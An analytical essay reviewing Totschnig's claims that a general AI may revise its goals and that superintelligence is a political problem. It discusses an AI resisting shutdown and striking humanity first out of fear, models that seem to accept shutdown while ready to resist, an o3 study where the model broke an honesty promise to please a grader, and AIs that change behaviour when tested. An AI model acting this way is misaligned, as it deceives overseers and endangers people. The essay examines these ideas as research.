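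On the evolutionary view, values are a product of evolution, and Totschnig expects an AI to acquire its values through its own evolution. Presumably this would involve many rounds of copying and modification, in which the goals that best helped AIs survive would spread. Goals would then change from one generation to the next without any AI having to decide to change its own, which seems closer to breeding than to autonomy.

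On the subjectivist view, an agent creates values by its own will. An AI that understood this would realize that its makers' wishes did not bind it and that it could choose another goal, but it could just as well continue with paper clips. If values instead come from what an agent already desires, as followers of Hume believe, the AI has even less reason to change.

The Kantian view therefore supports Totschnig most, because it implies that any agent that reasons well enough can discover the right values, and it explains why those values would bind the agent. The subjectivist view supports him least, because it allows a change of goal without making one likely.

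### Recent work on whether rational agents must keep their goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the finality argument in a different way in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and protecting their goals from change. Southan and colleagues argue that it is not irrational for an agent to abandon its goal. The agent can take the means to achieve the goal while it has it, and has no obligation to serve the goal after abandoning it.

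In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. Under Southan and colleagues' view, she is not irrational if she doesn't press the button. The critic disagrees because, when Marian decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing it.

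The dispute depends on how an agent evaluates its future. If it maximizes the expected total value of future states as measured by its present goal, it has a reason to protect that goal. If it instead measures each state by the goal it will have at that time, it would do best to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

The critic is right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. Bostrom's paper clip maker has a goal of this kind. But the finality argument is supposed to hold for every rational agent, and its defenders have not shown that every goal must be of this kind.

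If Southan and colleagues are right, rationality permits an AI to change its final goal, as Totschnig thinks it may. But they offer no reason to expect such a change, and Southan says in the discussion that they don't predict one in the paper. They also leave aside the kind of change that interests Totschnig. Their argument concerns agents that are good at choosing means, whereas his general AI chooses its ends on the basis of reasons.

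### From "may change" to "will change"

Totschnig's claim grows stronger through the paper. He begins by saying that a general AI "may very well" change its final goal. In the part on validity, he says "we can be sure" it will not pursue just any goal that people give it. He concludes that both the fear of a paper clip AI and the hope of a superintelligence under human control are unfounded.

The fear and the hope require different arguments. People who hope to control a superintelligence by giving it the right goal need to be confident that it will keep that goal, so a serious possibility that it won't is enough to undermine their plan. Totschnig makes a good case for that possibility, which is also enough to support his political conclusion that people should prepare to coexist with an AI they do not control.

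To dismiss the fear of a paper clip AI, Totschnig would have to show that it would give up its goal, and do so in time. An AI might become very dangerous before it understood enough to question its goal. It might also adopt a new goal that is equally bad for humans, and Totschnig insists that nobody can foresee what it would choose.

There may be less to fear even from an AI that never changes its goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show that AIs would seek power and disempower humanity.

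### Goals in the models of 2026

Totschnig explained the fixed goals of the AI systems of 2020 by their narrowness. A self-driving car's model of the world covers only road traffic and stays the same while the car operates, so the car cannot learn anything that would make it doubt the point of driving. The leading models of 2026, by contrast, can discuss almost any subject, including their own training and the nature of goals, and can carry out long tasks as agents. They have much of the breadth that he expected of a general AI, although their trained parameters usually stay fixed while they work.

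*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that generate and modify their own objectives. But these objectives are often steps towards a task that a user has set. An agent that decides to write tests before it repairs a program, for example, is autonomous in the engineer's sense.

Training can more deeply change what a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In this kind of run, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward.

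They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

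This result casts doubt on the idea that an AI simply has the goal its makers meant to give it, but it does not show an AI revising its goal in the way Totschnig describes. The model did not have to examine its goal and find it unjustified, since training favours whatever strategy scores well. The two copies may even have had the same final goal. If that goal was to please the grader, their different beliefs about the grader would explain why they behaved so differently.

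Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may seek approval as an end in itself or to protect another aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their method does not distinguish between these motives. A model that sought approval to avoid modification would be behaving as expected under the finality argument. A model would provide evidence for Totschnig's claim if it gave up an aim without further training because it had come to think the aim unjustified, and kept to this decision when it believed nobody was grading it.

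## The argument that superintelligence is a political problem

If people cannot count on an advanced AI to keep the goal they gave it, they need another way to stay safe from it. Totschnig had already looked for one in "The problem of superintelligence: Political, not technological", published online in August 2017. He expects that people will have to live in peace with other intelligent agents while each side can seriously harm or destroy the other, a situation he calls mutual vulnerability.

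Totschnig argues that the control approach is probably mistaken and that it may backfire. These two charges are independent. The first relies partly on his view that an AI may change its goal, but someone who expects an AI to keep its goal forever can still worry that it would fight back against people who tried to restrain it.

### Mutual vulnerability

In the paper, Totschnig cites Hobbes and Kant, who both wrote about rivals with no common ruler. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that without a government even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. Everyone is therefore in danger, including people who want only to keep what they have, and it is often reasonable to attack first. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace.

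This solution does not work for humanity and an AI, since nobody has authority over both. The AI could become the sovereign, but people would be its subjects, which is hardly what Totschnig means by coexistence. Kant's proposal in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) fits better. He wanted states to stay independent and join a federation to prevent war, which would have no power to command them.

Hobbes also assumed that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill one another. A superintelligence far surpasses human beings by definition, so it is not obvious what it would have to fear from them. The most plausible answer is that it would run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people would supply for some time. Mutual vulnerability is therefore most likely early on, before an AI can do without human help. In his later work on the subject, Totschnig writes about a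 general AI rather than a superintelligence, which makes the situation easier to believe.

### An AI that attacks out of fear

Totschnig developed the charge that control may backfire in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, which he presented at a conference on computer ethics in Chicago (2023) and published as a full paper in the journal *Foresight* (2025). Besides Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, he now criticizes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy and the physicist Max Tegmark. In his view, they have concentrated on the danger that an AI will carry out its task in a way its makers did not foresee. The paper clip maker, for example, destroys people only because it can use what they are made of.

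In Totschnig's scenario, by contrast, the AI intends to destroy people. It and humanity are vulnerable to each other, and it comes to see humanity as a threat to its existence, which could lead to all-out war.

Totschnig overstates his case when he says that the other writers have neglected this possibility. Omohundro had already predicted that AIs would resist being shut down, and Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is sure of winning. Totschnig's scenario is distinctive in that the two sides go to war while people can still destroy the AI, but others have described this too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both of his papers for the idea alongside several other works, two of them from 2016. They describe it as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect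 itself alarm the other. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Both may then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

The scenario can arise even if the AI's goal never changes. An AI whose only goal is ever to make paper clips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not make any afterward. A change of goal could help, because the AI might come to care about the people it was threatening, but it could also make the AI a less reliable partner. Humanity might make peace with an AI and find ten years later that its goal had changed. Totschnig's case that an AI may revise its goal therefore makes peaceful coexistence both more necessary and harder to secure.

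### The prisoner's dilemma

"Prisoner's dilemma" is one of the keywords of the 2023 abstract. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they turn on each other than if they cooperate. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from Totschnig. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and humanity's second, and higher is better.

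| | Humanity holds back | Humanity strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humanity holds back, the AI gets 3 by holding back and 4 by striking. If humanity strikes, the AI gets 0 by holding back and 1 by striking. The AI therefore does better by striking in either case, and so does humanity. As a result, both strike and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

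With these numbers, each side would rather destroy the other than live in peace with it. If peace is instead worth 5 to each, neither has any reason to attack an opponent that is certain to hold back. The AI then does better to hold back if it thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It fits Rendall and colleagues' security dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because both sides want peace and fight only out of fear.

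Attempts at control can destroy this trust, or even give the AI a reason to strike no matter what humanity does. If people install an off-switch, limit the AI's access to computers and retrain it whenever they dislike what it does, peace is worth less to the AI. If its value falls from 5 to 4.5, the AI does better to hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that humanity will too. If the value falls to 3, the AI's payoffs are those in the table, and it does better to strike, whatever it expects humanity to do. Humanity still values peace at 5 and would hold back if the AI did. But if people realize that the AI will strike, they do better to strike too, and each side ends up with 1. The restrictions may also make the AI less trusting, since people who install an off-switch are presumably prepared to use it.

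But restrictions can also make an attack less likely to succeed. If they reduce what the AI gains from a surprise attack from 4 to 2, while peace is still worth 3, the AI again does better to hold back whenever it thinks humanity will probably hold back too. Control is therefore most dangerous when it is harsh enough to make peace unattractive to the AI but too weak to make an attack hopeless. Totschnig's warning applies to this kind of control, and it is an open question how much of the control people could exercise would be of this kind.

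### Why the two sides might fail to reach a deal

The table leaves out negotiation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a model in which two sides either agree on how to divide some resources or fight over them. War destroys some of the resources, so both sides can gain by avoiding it. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the total, from fighting. Both would be better off with any division that gave each more than that. Goldstein therefore asks why they might still fail to agree. He limits the question to AIs that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as human beings.

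The two sides might disagree about who would win. In the example, no division satisfies both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent. If each is 80 per cent sure of victory, each will demand at least 64 per cent of the resources. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs have never fought a war to learn from. He adds that people who think of AIs as docile servants may feel certain of victory and see no need to bargain. This supports Totschnig's complaint about treating a superintelligence as a merely technological problem.

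Two sides that agree about their chances of winning may still fight if one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and the AI's chance of winning a war is 10 per cent in the first and 90 per cent in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period controls the resources of both, and a war in either period destroys a fifth of the resources at stake. Humanity can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from fighting at once. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period and 0.28 in the second, a total of 1.28, because the AI would not accept less than the 0.72 it could by then expect from fighting. Humanity would therefore do better to attack immediately, and an AI that understood this might attack first. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing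 nuclear weapons.

Goldstein points out that some agreements would make one side stronger. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and has to trust people not to exploit their advantage. People face the same problem if they allow an AI to improve itself. This gives Totschnig a better argument than the prisoner's dilemma does, because it explains why the off-switch, a standard proposal for controlling AI, is especially hard to agree on.

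However, Goldstein's own proposals include measuring AI capabilities more accurately, limiting how fast they grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs, which are all forms of control. In his model, restricting an AI may provoke it, but leaving it free to grow may provoke humanity. Giving up on control would therefore only change which side has more reason to start a war.

Goldstein also argues that such a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits that both recognize, such as sparing civilians or not crossing a river, partly because each side has civilians and territory of its own to protect. An AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by matching each human city with a cluster of computers that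 people would destroy if the city were attacked.

He also suggests giving AIs a part in democratic government, since democracies almost never fight one another. This is close to Kant's view that republics would be the most peaceful members of a federation. But the evidence for peace between democracies comes from states with human voters, and an AI that can copy itself could soon outnumber the humans.

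### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib and Goldstein propose another way to make peace more attractive in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the law could change this by allowing AIs to own property and make contracts. Both sides could then profit from trade, and they would lose all future trade if they went to war. In the table, rights would raise the value of peace above what either side could gain from a surprise attack.

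This argument does not require an AI to be conscious or to deserve rights, because people would grant the rights for their own safety. The proposal is the kind of political arrangement that Totschnig concludes is needed, although it does not depend on his view that an AI may change its goal.

An AI with property could buy more computing power, so granting it rights would make it stronger, and Goldstein considers this kind of bargain unstable. The AI would also depend on human courts to protect its rights and on legislatures not to abolish them. Foreign investors face a similar risk and still invest, partly because governments want them to invest again. Humanity and an AI could rely on each other in the same way as long as each had something the other wanted.

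*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines how a superintelligence would treat people as their position weakens. It cooperates when people can credibly punish it for misbehaving. If it is too strong to punish, it may still have economic reasons to limit what it takes from them, and even a superintelligence with no long-term interest in humanity may gain from trading on credit. But people become worse off with each step. If this is right, trade can continue after mutual vulnerability ends, though possibly on poor terms for people.

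### The case for control

Defenders of the control approach can reply that mutual vulnerability may be brief or may never occur. An AI might be too weak to threaten humanity one month and too strong for humanity to threaten it the next. That would leave little time to negotiate, and the AI would have less reason to keep any agreement once people could no longer hurt it. For this reason, Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans from his analysis, and compares them to people who step on anthills.

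Early control might also prevent the standoff. Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop an AI determined to thwart them only before it became superintelligent. An AI that cannot yet do much damage also cannot fight a war over the restrictions people place on it, so controlling it at that stage is easier and carries the least risk of the conflict Totschnig describes.

This is a strong reply, but it assumes that people will notice in time that an AI is becoming dangerous. According to Rendall and colleagues, experts disagree about whether people would. Leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. The reply is also weaker if AIs improve slowly or depend on human industry for decades, because mutual vulnerability could then last long enough for political arrangements to matter.

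Both approaches are harder to carry out because humanity is divided. Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States and China might neglect safety in a race to build a general AI, and one careless developer could undo everyone else's caution. Political agreements are likewise vulnerable, because an AI that had made peace with most governments could still offer its help to another that hoped to dominate the world.

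There is already evidence of AIs evading control. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. But the systems did so to get reward, not to defend themselves against people. The incidents therefore support the worry that AIs will carry out their tasks in harmful ways more than they support Totschnig's worry that an AI will attack out of fear.

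Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a current example of the control approach. As *THE Journal* reported in September 2026, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models would have to accept shutdown, and they would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

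If such training succeeded, it would avoid the conflict that Totschnig describes. An AI that really accepted shutdown would have no reason to see an off-switch as a threat, and the switch would not make peace less valuable to it. His war scenario concerns an AI that people restrain against its will, whereas Microsoft wants models that accept shutdown willingly. To answer this, Totschnig needs his other argument, that an AI may change its goal, because a model that once accepted shutdown might later reject it. Training could also produce a model that only appears to accept shutdown, leaving people to rely on an off-switch that the AI was ready to resist.
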